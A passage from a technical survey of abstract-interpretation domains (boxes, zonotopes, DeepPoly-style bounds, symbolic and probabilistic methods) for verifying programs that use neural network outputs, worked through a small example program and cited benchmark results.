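The product did best on every network. With 40 ReLUs it took about 38 minutes, compared with 37 for DeepPoly alone, but with 20 ReLUs it took about twice as long as DeepPoly. The second-best domain varied, and on the network with 12 ReLUs even boxes did better than DeepPoly and Neurify. Mazzucato and Urban attribute the symbolic domain's good results on the smaller networks to its lower bound for an unstable ReLU, which is always 0, while the sloping lower lines of DeepPoly and Neurify can fall below 0.

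Libra's domains exchange only intervals, and Mazzucato and Urban leave exchanging symbolic bounds to future work. After a network call, a program analyser can also gain precision by evaluating each later expression in several domains and intersecting the results. In the example, DeepSymbol's expression gives the exact ranges of y and y2 − y1, and DeepPoly's input-output summary gives the exact range of d. Each returns only a few numbers.

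Combining domains does not always help. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, tested PolyZono, which keeps DeepPoly-style bounds and a zonotope for every unit. On 32 image classifiers, it was exactly as precise as DeepPoly and always slower. A second combination, ZID, uses zonotopes in the early layers, intervals in the middle and DeepPoly at the end. It was faster than DeepPoly on all 32 networks and averaged 51 percent precision, compared with 23 percent for intervals and 74 percent for DeepPoly. The tests included no surrounding program, so they do not show whether PolyZono's zonotope would help with code that reuses the outputs.

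The last table compares the domains on the example program, assuming the analyser simplifies each expression before converting it to an interval. The true range of d is [0, 0.5], and y2 − y1 is always 0.1.

| Domain | What it stores | Unstable ReLU | Range of d | Range of y2 − y1 | Cost | What the program analyser must support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | One interval per variable | Interval from 0 to u | [−1.5, 2] | [−1.4, 1.6] | One forward pass, two numbers per unit | Intervals |
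| Zonotope (DeepZ) | A constant and weights on shared noise symbols | Parallel strip with a new symbol | [−0.375, 0.5] | 0.1 | One forward pass that slows with each unstable unit | Noise symbols with the same names in both tools |
| DeepPoly-style | Two linear bounds over earlier units, and an interval | Two lines whose slopes can differ | [0, 0.5] | 0.1, or [−0.4, 0.6] from a summary | Back-substitution for every unit and every new expression; little for a summary | Bounds of all hidden units, or linear inequalities for a summary |
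| Symbolic (ReluVal) | Two expressions over the inputs | Usually the constants 0 and u | [−1.5, 2] | [−1.4, 1.6] | One forward pass, with one weight per input in each expression | Intervals and two expressions per variable |
| Symbolic (DeepSymbol) | One expression over inputs and new symbols | New symbol between 0 and u | [−1.5, 2] | 0.1 | One forward pass, with longer expressions as symbols accumulate | Intervals, one expression per variable and the new symbols |
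| Symbolic (Neurify) | Two expressions over the inputs | Two lines, parallel in the example | [−0.375, 0.5] | [−0.275, 0.475] | About the same as ReluVal | Two expressions per variable, or one with an interval constant |
| Symbolic with fresh variables | Expressions over inputs and selected units, plus those units' bounds | Fresh variable with two linear bounds | [0, 0.5] | 0.1 | One forward pass, with a limit on fresh variables | Expressions, and the stored bounds of the selected units |

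## Branches that compare the output with the input

Even the exact range of d, [0, 0.5], does not determine whether the program raises the warning, so the verifier has to follow both branches. The program enters the warning branch only when d > 0.25, which means y is greater than x + 0.25. In that branch, the verifier can discard draws that don't meet this condition and so tighten its bounds on x and y, which also limits how probable the warning can be.

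Miné's *Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* defines a rule for guards as sound if it keeps every state that passes the test, so a verifier can ignore a guard and still be sound. Which states it can safely discard depends on how much information it has kept about the relationship between the input x and the output y.

### The warning branch in each domain

The warning occurs only for x below −0.75, where y is −0.5. A box records only that x is in [−1, 1] and y is in [−0.5, 1]. The guard requires x < y − 0.25, and y is at most 1, so the guard only lowers the upper bound on x to 0.75. It also implies that y exceeds −0.75, which the box already guarantees. Even lowering the bound on x requires the verifier to store the relation d = y − x. If it stores only an interval for d, the guard narrows that interval to [0.25, 2] and leaves the bounds on x and y unchanged.

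With a zonotope, d is 0.0625 − 0.25·e1 + 0.1875·e2, and the guard becomes

−0.25·e1 + 0.1875·e2 > 0.1875

Since e2 is at most 1, e1 must be negative. Since e1 is at least −1, e2 must exceed −1/3. The new limits are e1 in [−1, 0] and e2 in [−1/3, 1], and because x is e1, x lies in [−1, 0].

The DeepPoly-style summary x ≤ y ≤ 0.75x + 0.25 leads to the same range. Its upper bound and the guard together require x + 0.25 < 0.75x + 0.25, which holds only for negative x.

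| Description of the branch | x | y | y − x, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | [−1, 0.75] | [−0.5, 1] | [−1.25, 2] |
| Zonotope with limits on e1 and e2 | [−1, 0] | [−0.75, 0.25] | [0, 0.5] |
| Zonotope with the guard as a constraint | [−1, 0] | [−0.75, 0.25] | [0.25, 0.5] |
| DeepPoly-style bounds with the guard | [−1, 0] | [−0.75, 0.25] | [0.25, 0.5] |
| Truth | [−1, −0.75] | −0.5 | [0.25, 0.5] |

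The relational methods remove half of the range of x, while the box removes an eighth. Their lower bound on y is looser than the box's, so a verifier that also keeps the box's interval for y can tighten the range of y to [−0.5, 0.25].

### Why guards are hard for zonotopes

On a graph of y against x, the zonotope is a parallelogram with corners at (−1, −0.875), (−1, −0.5), (1, 1) and (1, 0.625). The guard leaves only a triangle with corners at (−1, −0.75), (−1, −0.5) and (0, 0.25). As with DeepPoly's triangle, no zonotope has this shape. Most cuts by a half-space, the set of points on one side of a straight boundary, also leave a shape that is not a zonotope. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010) point out in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* that there is also no best zonotope enclosing the remaining piece. Several may enclose it without any of them lying inside the others.

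Their remedy is to leave the affine forms as they are and restrict the noise symbols. In the simplest version, the verifier stores one interval per symbol, as in the calculation above. This takes little computation but loses part of the guard's constraint. The limits on e1 and e2 form a rectangle with twice the area of the triangle of values that pass the test. The rectangle's corner at e1 = 0 and e2 = −1/3 gives d = 0, far below the threshold, which is why the recomputed range in the table starts at 0. In the branch without a warning, where d ≤ 0.25, the limits don't change, because every value of e1 is still possible with some value of e2, and vice versa.

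Ghorbal and colleagues show how much the limits help on a short program without a network. The program takes x in [0, 10] and computes y = x² − x. It then replaces y with x/10 if y is at least 0, and with x² + 2 otherwise. The final y always lies in [0, 3]. Intervals, polyhedra and plain zonotopes all return [0, 102] or worse, because none of them can turn the condition on y into a condition on x. In affine form, x is 5 + 5·e1 and y is 32.5 + 45·e1 + 12.5·e2, so a negative y requires e1 to be at most −0.444. This keeps x below about 2.8 in the second branch (the true bound is 1) and narrows the computed range for the final y to [0, 9.72].

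The limits help here only because the later arithmetic uses them too. The tool approximates x² around the centre of e1's restricted range. If it used the centre of the original range, the upper end in that branch would be about 29.8.

The same paper tests the method on several small numerical programs, again without networks. The table shows four of them. The last two search for the input at which a piecewise function equals 1.

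| Program | True range | Polyhedra | Plain zonotope | Zonotope with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear tests with quadratic expressions | [0, 1875] | [−2578, 4687] | [−2,000,000, 5,000,000] | [−312, 1875] |
| Cosine approximated by cubic pieces | [−1, 1] | [−1.5, 1] | [−4.43, 4.71] | [−1, 1] |
| Inverse of a piecewise linear function | 0.1 | [0.1, 0.4] | [−1, 1] | [0.1, 1] |
| Inverse of a piecewise quadratic function | 0.36 | [−0.8, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−0.8, 1] |

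Plain zonotopes do worst in every row, even though they handle the arithmetic between the tests well. Polyhedra do best on the third program, which is entirely linear. FLUCTUAT, which keeps ordinary intervals for the variables alongside their affine forms, got [0, 2500] on the first program. This interval has a better lower end than the zonotope with limits gives, but a worse upper end.

### Constrained zonotopes

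To keep the whole guard, the verifier has to store it as a constraint that links several symbols. A constrained zonotope does this, and Zhang and Xu, in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, use a version in which all the constraints are equations. An inequality becomes an equation with the help of one more noise symbol, which measures how far the state lies beyond the boundary. For the warning their rule gives

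0.25·e1 − 0.1875·e2 + 0.125·e3 = −0.3125

Substituting this into the form for d gives d = 0.375 + 0.125·e3, whose range is [0.25, 0.5]. As the new symbol e3 goes from −1 to 1, d goes from the threshold to the largest difference that the zonotope allows, so the substitution preserves the guard's constraint in full.

The verifier then has to solve two linear programs to find each variable's range, and another to determine whether a branch is reachable. The reachability program finds values of the symbols that satisfy the equations and are as close to 0 as possible. If any of these values is still outside [−1, 1], no run takes the branch. The alarm branch requires d > 0.6, but d cannot exceed 0.5, so this test rules out the branch and the verifier drops it.

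Like Trapiello and colleagues, Zhang and Xu match the symbols of the network's output with those of its input, which preserves the link between the two after the call. Each unstable ReLU enclosed in a triangle adds four new symbols and three equations, so a network with 300 unstable units would add 1,200 symbols and 900 equations before the program reached its first guard.

The inequality version from Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, needs only one new symbol and two constraints per unstable unit. In Debbas and colleagues' tests on aircraft networks, it narrowed the error ranges by about a third on average but took about 190 times as long as plain zonotopes. They gave the solver two seconds per linear program and, if it ran out of time, used the plain zonotope's bound, which is always sound. Using up to four constraints per rounding step instead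 of two hardly changed the bounds, and the two-constraint version was 35 to 46 percent faster. The constraints in these tests came from the networks' own units, so the results show how long solving takes but give little evidence of how much precision would improve at a program's guards.

### Adding a guard to linear bounds

DeepPoly-style bounds are linear inequalities, and so is a linear guard. In the warning branch, the guard y > x + 0.25 can replace the old lower bound y ≥ x because it is tighter for every x. Other guards may be tighter only for some x. For example, y > 0 is tighter than y ≥ x when x is negative but looser when x is positive. DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound per variable, so the verifier must either discard one of the two or store both and use a solver instead of back-substitution.

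A verifier that keeps every constraint is in effect using polyhedra, which can become very slow. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot's *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+* compares polyhedra with zonotopes on five rounds of a square-root calculation for inputs between 16 and 20. Polyhedra took 310 seconds and gave bounds of [2.22, 6.56], while zonotopes took about a millisecond and gave tighter bounds of [3.97, 4.51]. Polyhedra handle this calculation badly because it multiplies variables, and they would do better on a program that only adds and compares.

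A compromise is to use the guard once to shrink the input box and then discard the guard. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) does this in network verification. It takes linear constraints on the inputs, which come from the property being proved or from fixing a ReLU as active or inactive, and computes how much each constraint narrows each input's range. It then keeps the tightest result for each input, without calling a solver. In the example, this gives x in [−1, 0], as before.

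The verifier can tighten the bounds further by analysing the network again on the smaller box. For x in [−1, 0], the hidden unit's input lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and DeepPoly's upper line becomes y ≤ 0.5x. The guard now requires x + 0.25 < 0.5x, so x < −0.5. In a third analysis, the hidden unit is stable and y is exactly −0.5, so the guard gives the true bound, x < −0.75.

Boxes also reach this result, but need seven analyses because each lowers the upper bound on x by only 0.25. With a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.25, boxes would need 151 analyses and the linear bounds 70, so a verifier should be able to stop early. If the program has changed x since the call, the verifier must first rewrite the guard in terms of the original draw.

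Each new analysis of a large network is slow. *Clip-and-Verify* describes a network with three hidden layers, of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, where a full new analysis takes 10 seconds and evaluating the old linear bounds on the smaller box takes 0.3 seconds. The faster method also gives hidden units tighter ranges, but it keeps lines that the verifier chose for the larger box.

### Joining the branches again

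After a branch the program usually goes on with code that both sides share, and the verifier merges its two descriptions with a join. Suppose the example continues as follows:

```
if d > 0.25 then z := y
else z := x
```

The difference z − x equals d in the first branch and 0 in the second, so it always lies in [0, 0.5]. A box analysis that does not use the guard joins [−0.5, 1] with [−1, 1] to get [−1, 1] for z, and then computes [−2, 2] for z − x.

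For zonotopes, Goubault, Putot and Védrine describe the standard join in *Modular Static Analysis with Zonotopes*. It handles one variable at a time. The new constant is the midpoint of the two ranges taken together. For each noise symbol, the join keeps whichever of the two weights is closer to 0, or drops the symbol if the weights have opposite signs. A new symbol then covers whatever is missing from the combined range. (If one range lies strictly inside the other, the rule averages the two forms and adds an error term.)

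Without the guard's restrictions, the forms to be joined are:

- z = 0.0625 + 0.75·e1 + 0.1875·e2, from the first branch;
- z = e1, from the second.

Their ranges are [−0.875, 1] and [−1, 1], so the new constant is 0. The new form keeps the smaller weight on e1, which is 0.75, and drops e2 because the second form lacks it. This gives z = 0.75·e1 + 0.25·e3, so z − x = −0.25·e1 + 0.25·e3 lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. That interval is a quarter of the box's width, but it now includes negative differences.

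Linear bounds do better here. The bounds x ≤ z ≤ 0.75x + 0.25 hold in both branches, so they can serve as the join, and they give z − x its exact range. But if the upper lines of two branches cross, the join needs a new line above both, and that line will be loose somewhere.

Every join drops the record of which branch a state came from, along with every fact that held in only one branch. For example, z − y was exactly 0 in the first branch, but after the zonotope join it ranges over [−0.5, 0.375]. In the program with x² − x, the joined form for y contains no e1, so y loses its entire link to the input. In general there is no single best join, because two zonotopes can have several minimal common enclosures but no smallest one, as Goubault and Putot established for their domain.

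A join that treats variables separately can also lose relationships that hold in both branches. For example, suppose the network has two outputs, y1 = y and y2 = y + 0.1, and one branch adds 1 to both while the other leaves them unchanged. The difference y2 − y1 is 0.1 in both branches, but the standard join gives each output its own new symbol with weight 0.5, which widens the difference to [−0.9, 1.1]. If the program compares the outputs after this branch, these bounds no longer establish which is larger.

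Goubault, Le Gall and Putot (2012), in *An Accurate Join for Zonotopes, Preserving Affine Input/Output Relations*, repair this with a "global join". It solves a system of linear equations to find the relations between variables and noise symbols that hold in both branches. It sets aside the variables that these relations determine, joins the others in the usual way, and rebuilds the missing ones from the relations. For the two outputs, y2 = y1 + 0.1 is such a relation, so the join computes a form only for y1, and both outputs share its new symbol. In one of the paper's test programs, which combines several linear functions, polyhedra and zonotopes with the global join found the exact result, but boxes, octagons (which bound sums and differences of two variables) and zonotopes with the standard join did not. The method finds only exact relations, so it doesn't help when two branches agree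 only approximately.

### When to keep branches apart

A verifier can also continue with both descriptions instead of joining them. This loses nothing, but the number of descriptions can double at every branch, so 20 branches in a row may leave about a million.

Unstable ReLUs pose the same choice inside the network. Goubault, Palumby and colleagues (2021) note in *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* that a ReLU network is a loop-free program in which each unit branches on the sign of its input. Treating the two sides of the example's single unit separately makes the analysis exact. For x at or above −0.5, y equals x and no input reaches the warning branch; for x below −0.5, y is −0.5 and only x < −0.75 passes the guard. The exact version of Zhang and Xu's method does this for every unit, and they warn that the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number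 of layers and units.

Sometimes no convex description is precise enough, however many linear constraints it has. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) Goubault, Palumby and colleagues give a network with inputs x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] and a unit that computes max(0, x1 − x2 − 1). The task is to prove that the unit's output stays below 0.5 when x1 is between −0.25 and 0.25. This is true, since the output is then at most 0.25. Over the whole input range, however, the output can be 0 at x1 = −1 and 1 at x1 = 1. A convex set that contains both points also contains the line between them, which reaches 0.625 at x1 = 0.25. Applying the guard −0.25 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.25 afterwards therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5.

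Their own domain, tropical polyhedra, is not convex in the ordinary sense. Its inequalities use the maximum in place of addition and addition in place of multiplication, so it represents a ReLU exactly and proves this property, but it must approximate ordinary weighted sums. If the guard comes straight after the call, a simpler fix for a convex method is to analyse the unit again with x1 in [−0.25, 0.25], which gives the right bound even with plain intervals.

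A compromise is to set a limit on the number of zonotopes and join them only when there are more. In *Optimization and Abstraction*, Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019) give the example of a network with two inputs in [0, 1] and two scores, where the second score is always at least 0.1 higher than the first. They split the zonotope where one hidden unit changes sign and apply the ReLU to each piece. Joining the pieces produces a zonotope that includes a point where both scores are 1.2, so the proof fails. Keeping the two pieces separate through the last layer proves the property.

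Their tool, Charon, learns from examples when to use such collections and how many pieces to allow. On image classifiers, it solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex, an exact solver. But Charon also searches for counterexamples and splits the input region, so these factors don't measure how much the separate zonotopes contribute. Splitting is standard practice. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), PyRAT combines zonotopes with splits of the input on small networks and splits of individual ReLUs on large ones.

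Whether the branches are worth analysing separately depends on the code that follows. For the program that sets z to y or x, two separate zonotopes would narrow the range of z − x only from [−0.5, 0.5] to [−0.375, 0.5], which hardly justifies analysing all later code twice. Separation is worthwhile when a guard makes many units stable, or when the states between the branches are unsafe although no run reaches them. It is also worthwhile when one branch soon turns out to be unreachable, because the extra analysis then ends.

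A single set can also represent both branches if some noise symbols may take only the values −1 and 1. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) study such sets, called hybrid constrained zonotopes, which add linear constraints and two-valued symbols to ordinary zonotopes. In the program that adds 1 to both outputs or to neither, restricting the join's shared new symbol to −1 and 1 makes it indicate whether 1 was added, and the join loses no information. Finding a range can still take exponential time, because the solver may have to try many combinations of the two-valued symbols.

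### Networks that choose an action

Many programs, like the Racetrack controller, use only the argmax of a network's scores (the position of the highest score) and treat it as an action or a class. The argmax partitions the input space into one region per action, so the action still depends on the input, but only on which region the input falls in.

Linear forms represent this relationship poorly. Suppose a network chooses action 1 if x is below −0.5 or above 0.5, and action 2 in between. It chooses action 1 at both −0.75 and 0.75, so any convex description of x and the action also allows action 1 at x = 0, halfway between them. With more than two actions, the numbering also causes trouble, as it did with moves 1 and 7 in the work of Christakis and colleagues. However, linear inequalities can represent the partition if there are only two actions, both of their regions are convex, and the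 verifier also restricts the action to whole numbers.

It is better to treat the argmax as a branch. In the case for action i, the score of i is at least as high as every other score, which gives one guard for each other action. With 9 actions, there are 9 cases of 8 guards each. Every guard compares two outputs, so its precision depends on how well the domain bounds their difference. Zonotopes with shared error symbols or full back-substitution do this much better than separate input-output summaries. If the network verifier also relates the scores to x, each guard narrows the range of x as the warning's guard did, and each case gives an action and a set of inputs that could have led to it.

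Verifying a branch that compares a network's output with its input requires more of a tool than the usual robustness check, where a proof shows that only one action is possible and the tool has no partition to track. Over its whole range of states, a controller normally chooses several actions, and the verifier preserves the link between state and action only while it keeps the cases separate. If the next movement uses the action directly, joining the cases before that movement allows every action to follow from every state.

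## From linked values to bounds on probability

The zonotope and the DeepPoly-style bounds both narrowed x to [−1, 0] at the guard for the warning. Half of all draws fall in that range, so the probability of a warning is at most 0.5, while the true value is 0.125. A verifier can turn a set of states into a useful probability only if it has kept track of which draws led to those states.

The analysis can lose two kinds of dependence between x and y: which pairs of values can occur together, and how probability is distributed over those pairs. The possible pairs determine whether a warning can occur, and the distribution determines how likely it is. A box keeps neither, so it can only bound the warning's probability by [0, 1].

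### Exact distributions with an unknown coupling

Suppose a verifier computes the distribution of y exactly but does not record that y was computed from x. Medical researchers face a similar problem. A drug trial gives them the distribution of outcomes with the drug and the distribution without it, but never both outcomes for the same patient.

In the example, x is uniform over [−1, 1]. The output y equals −0.5 with probability 0.25 and is otherwise uniform between −0.5 and 1. A coupling of x and y is a joint distribution whose marginals are these two distributions. The program produces the coupling y = f(x), but a verifier that doesn't retain this relationship must allow for every possible coupling.

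The Fréchet inequalities hold for every coupling. If one event has probability a and another has probability b, then both occur together with a probability of at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of a and b. The lower limit is enough to bound the warning from both sides:

- If x < −0.75 and y ≥ −0.5, then y − x > 0.25 and the program raises the warning. These conditions have probabilities 0.125 and 1, so the warning has probability at least 0.125 + 1 − 1 = 0.125.
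- If x ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0.25, then y − x ≤ 0.25 and there is no warning. These conditions have probabilities 0.5 and 0.625, so the program stays silent with probability at least 0.125. The warning therefore has probability at most 0.875.

Other cut-off points for x and y might give tighter bounds. Kolmogorov asked for the best possible bounds on the distribution of a sum, and Makarov and Rüschendorf independently found them in 1982. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, give the version for a difference. For the warning, it requires the function

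D(t) = P(y ≤ t + 0.25) − P(x < t)

The probability of no warning is at least the largest value of D(t) and at most 1 plus its smallest value. D(t) is 0.125 for every t from −0.75 to 0.75, and it approaches −0.125 as t rises towards −0.75. It always stays between −0.125 and 0.125, so the probability of no warning lies in [0.125, 0.875], and so does the probability of a warning. No choice of cut-off points gives tighter bounds.

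The true program attains the lower end. Giving the network x + 0.26 instead of x, with values above 1 wrapped around to the bottom of the range, comes close to the upper end. The shifted input is still uniform over [−1, 1], so the output's distribution is unchanged. But f never returns less than its input, so y − x is at least 0.26 whenever x < 0.74, and the warning has probability 0.87. Reducing the shift toward 0.25 brings the probability as close to 0.875 as desired.

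The same calculation bounds the probability of the impossible alarm by [0, 0.7]. Assuming independence would wrongly give the warning a probability of about 0.406.

Zhang and Richardson also correct an older formula that is common in causal inference. Its lower bound can be too loose if the subtracted variable takes a single value with positive probability. ReLU networks often produce such values, as f does at −0.5, so the correction can matter when a program subtracts a network's output. The correction doesn't affect d, which subtracts x.

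### Bounding the difference for each draw

A verifier that keeps x as the actual random draw can bound d separately for each x. Suppose it knows two functions with L(x) ≤ d ≤ U(x) for every draw. Then for any threshold c,

P(L(x) > c) ≤ P(d > c) ≤ P(U(x) > c)

The outer probabilities depend only on x, whose distribution the program specifies. DeepPoly's bounds are L(x) = 0 and U(x) = 0.25 − 0.25x. L never exceeds 0.25, and U exceeds it when x is negative, so the warning's probability lies in [0, 0.5]. The zonotope has the same upper function. Its lower function, −0.125 − 0.25x, exceeds 0.25 only for x < −1.5, which is outside the range of the draw, so the zonotope also gives [0, 0.5].

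| What the verifier keeps | Bounds on the warning's probability |
|---|---|
| The box's interval for d, [−1.5, 2] | [0, 1] |
| The exact interval for d, [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] |
| Exact distributions of x and y, coupling unknown | [0.125, 0.875] |
| The draw x and an interval for y | [0.125, 0.875] |
| The draw x and a zonotope for y | [0, 0.5] |
| The draw x and DeepPoly-style bounds on y | [0, 0.5] |
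| The draw x, DeepPoly-style bounds and the interval for y | [0.125, 0.5] |
| True probability | 0.125 |

DeepPoly's bounds give the exact range of d. But a verifier that concretises d to [0, 0.5] before computing the probability again bounds the probability by [0, 1], because the interval no longer shows which draws put d above 0.25.

Even a plain interval for y is useful if the verifier keeps x as a random draw. The difference then lies between −0.5 − x and 1 − x, which bounds the event's probability to [0.125, 0.875]. Knowing the exact distribution of y, and not just its range, would not tighten these bounds for this event.

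The interval's lower end, y ≥ −0.5, also complements the linear bounds because it proves that the warning is certain for x < −0.75, while DeepPoly's lower line, y ≥ x, never proves a warning certain. With slope 0 instead of 1, DeepPoly would give the same lower bound but lose the exact range of d.

Combining information about the pairs with information about the separate distributions can give a tighter bound. The mean of x is 0 and the mean of y is 0.0625, so d has mean 0.0625 under any coupling. DeepPoly's bounds prove that d is never negative. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its mean, then gives a probability of at most 0.0625/0.25 = 0.25. This is half of what the linear bounds give alone, but it requires the mean of the network's output, which a verifier may not know.

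### Noise symbols without a distribution

The zonotope represents d as 0.0625 − 0.25·e1 + 0.1875·e2. Here e1 is the draw x, which is uniformly distributed, and e2 represents the ReLU error, which has no distribution. To compute sound probabilities, the verifier must preserve the output's dependence on e1 and assume the worst value of e2 for each draw.

It is wrong to treat e2 as a second, independent uniform draw, for example by sampling points evenly from the zonotope. Doing so gives the warning a probability of 1/6, about 0.167, which errs on the side of caution.

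With a threshold of 0.45 instead of 0.25, the same shortcut dangerously underestimates the probability of a warning. The program raises the warning for x < −0.95, which has probability 0.025. Treating e2 as independent and uniform gives only 0.0067, just over a quarter of the true value. The sound upper function exceeds 0.45 for x < −0.8, so it gives a correct upper bound of 0.1.

The shortcut fails because e2 depends on x. For x below −0.5, the true value of e2 is −3 − 4x, so it approaches 1 as x approaches −1. Both symbols then raise d in the same runs, which would rarely happen if they were independent.

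Joins and order reduction also create symbols without a distribution. A verifier that merges e1 into such a symbol can no longer use the distribution of x, so it should not merge the symbols for random draws. The program does define the joint distribution of symbols for two separate random draws, usually as independent, so the verifier can safely use it.

### Interval traces and linear functions of the draws

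Beutner and colleagues' tool, GuBPI, keeps results tied to draws throughout. It runs the program on interval traces, which list an interval instead of a number for each random draw. Since every draw is uniform on [0, 1], the probability of an interval trace is the product of its intervals' widths. Interval arithmetic gives a range for the program's result.

For a lower bound, the traces must not overlap except at their edges, or the sum would count some draws twice. For an upper bound, they must cover all draws except a set of probability 0. If the program conditions on data, each run also has a weight, and the tool multiplies each trace's probability by the smallest weight in it for the lower bound and the largest for the upper bound.

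Beutner and colleagues prove that these bounds are always sound. They also prove that the bounds come arbitrarily close to the true probability with enough interval traces, provided that the program ends with probability 1 and meets some further conditions. One of these conditions is that each guard uses a drawn value at most once, which avoids the dependency problem.

The warning's guard breaks this condition, because y − x contains x twice. Narrow intervals still work for the threshold 0.25, but they would fail if the program branched on d > 0. That event has probability 0.25, since d is 0 for every x ≥ −0.5. For any interval [a, b] in that region, interval arithmetic gives d the range [a − b, b − a], which includes positive numbers, so the upper bound on the probability stays at 1 however narrow the intervals are. A verifier that tracks the relation y = x there computes d = 0, which rules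 out d > 0.

GuBPI also has a linear variant that can use this fact. It gives each draw a symbol, follows each path through the program's branches separately, and writes values as linear functions of the draws plus an interval. The guards on a path define a polytope, a region with flat sides, in the space of draws. For a program without conditioning and with only uniform draws, the volume of this region is the path's probability. If a value contains an interval, the lower bound counts only draws for which every value in the interval passes the guard, and the upper bound counts draws for which at least one does.

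If its ReLU is written as an ordinary branch, the example splits into two paths at the network, and d is an exact linear function of x on each path. The linear variant therefore gives exactly 0.125. But each further ReLU can double the number of paths, and Beutner and colleagues report that even some ordinary programs without loops have too many paths for GuBPI.

An input-output summary could replace these paths. Beutner and colleagues' tests contain no neural networks, so this is an inference from how their rules work. GuBPI already replaces recursive functions that exceed its depth limit with an interval that bounds their result for any argument. For a network, it could substitute a linear function of the draws plus an interval. Neurify's result for the example, y = 0.75x + [−0.125, 0.25], has this form. After the subtraction, the rules for guards give [0, 0.5], the same as the zonotope.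 As in Miné's domain, DeepPoly's two slopes would require a wider strip or two expressions. A program that used y twice could still lose precision.

Normal draws need one more step, because they are unbounded and a summary holds only for the inputs the verifier analysed. For a standard normal draw, the verifier could analyse the network on [−4, 4] and add the probability of a draw outside that interval, about 0.00006, to each upper bound.

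In tests on 18 questions about programs without conditioning, GuBPI often gave much tighter bounds than an earlier tool by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, although it was usually slower. For one question the earlier tool returned [0.44, 3.10], whose upper bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1, while GuBPI returned [0.868, 0.967]. The two tools gave contradictory bounds on a few questions. Beutner and colleagues checked some of these with a million random runs, and the results were consistent with GuBPI's bounds.

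GuBPI took 84 minutes on the lost pedestrian example, while simulation-based calibration, a statistical check on the sampling method, was still inconclusive after 32 hours. However, GuBPI's work grows exponentially with the number of random draws. It took 39 seconds on a one-dimensional mixture model and 4 hours on the two-dimensional version, where simulation-based calibration took 1.5 hours. A program that feeds hundreds of random numbers to a network would take GuBPI far too long.

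### Probability boxes and weighted intervals

Sometimes the distribution of a draw is itself uncertain. For instance, a sensor's error may be normal with a mean between 0 and 1. A probability box, or p-box, describes such a variable X by lower and upper bounds on P(X ≤ t) for every t. If the bounds are equal everywhere, the p-box is an ordinary distribution. If the verifier has only an interval containing X, the bounds are 0 and 1 for every t inside it.

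To compute with a p-box, a verifier can replace it with an interval Dempster-Shafer structure, which is a finite list of intervals with weights that add up to 1. The structure does not specify how each weight is spread within its interval. An event's probability is at least the total weight of the intervals that lie inside it and at most the total weight of those that intersect it.

Arithmetic on these structures needs to know how the variables depend on each other. Suppose a verifier describes x by [−1, 0] and [0, 1], and y by [−0.5, 0] and [0, 1], each with weight 0.5. Subtraction gives four intervals for d:

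| | x in [−1, 0] | x in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| y in [−0.5, 0] | [−0.5, 1] | [−1.5, 0] |
| y in [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |

If x and y were independent, each cell would have weight 0.25. A warning is impossible only in the top right cell, so the probability of a warning would be at most 0.75. If the dependence is unknown, that cell could have weight 0, so the bounds are [0, 1]. With more and narrower intervals, the bounds for unknown dependence approach the [0.125, 0.875] computed above. The bounds that assume independence approach 0.406, so they eventually exclude the true probability.

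Probabilistic affine forms add probabilities to affine forms by giving each noise symbol weighted intervals instead of just the range [−1, 1]. In the example, e1 can have many narrow intervals that approximate the uniform distribution, while e2 has the single interval [−1, 1] with weight 1. The bounds on the warning then approach [0, 0.5]. It no longer matters whether the verifier treats e1 and e2 as independent, because the verifier assumes nothing about where e2 lies in its interval.

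*Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, by Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, compares these methods on a network with two inputs, one layer of two ReLUs and two outputs. The inputs are independent and uniform over [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. Their own method, the zonotopic Dempster-Shafer structure, attaches weights to zonotopes instead of intervals. It divides each input's range into pieces and runs a separate zonotope analysis for every combination of pieces. The table gives the results with 1,000 pieces per input.

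| Method | First output at most −2 | Second output at least 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted intervals | [0, 0.063] | [0.062, 0.502] |
| Probabilistic affine forms | [0, 0.251] | [0, 0.751] |
| Weighted zonotopes | [0, 0.000003] | [0.25, 0.251] |
| True probability | 0 | 0.25 |

Probabilistic affine forms do worst here because they approximate each ReLU only once, over the whole input range. Dividing the inputs into finer pieces describes them better but does not shrink the ReLU errors. Weighted zonotopes approximate the ReLUs again for each combination of pieces, so their errors shrink as the pieces get finer. They depend on this subdivision because they do not use the distribution within a piece. With a single piece, they would bound the probability of the warning in the example program only by [0, 1].

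Goubault and colleagues also tested a version of weighted intervals that tracks a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on each other, separately from their individual distributions. With 1,000 pieces, this version narrowed the bounds on the second output from [0.062, 0.502] to [0.248, 0.252]. Both versions use intervals, so most of the original width came from not knowing how probability was distributed over combinations of values.

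A ReLU complicates this method because it creates a point mass at 0, which leaves part of the copula undetermined. The verifier then has to merge some intervals to stay sound. With normal inputs and only 10 pieces, the copula version gave [0, 0.98] for the second output, much worse than the [0, 0.27] obtained without a copula. The copula version's intervals also widen with each layer, as in ordinary interval arithmetic.

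The weighted zonotopes also work on larger networks. Goubault and colleagues used them on networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, to bound the probability that the first of five scores is the highest. They divided the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 pieces, giving 600,000 combinations. The analysis took 40 to 52 seconds for each of nine networks. The bounds were [0, 0.020] for one network and [0.00006, 0.136] for another. The second interval may be too wide to be useful.

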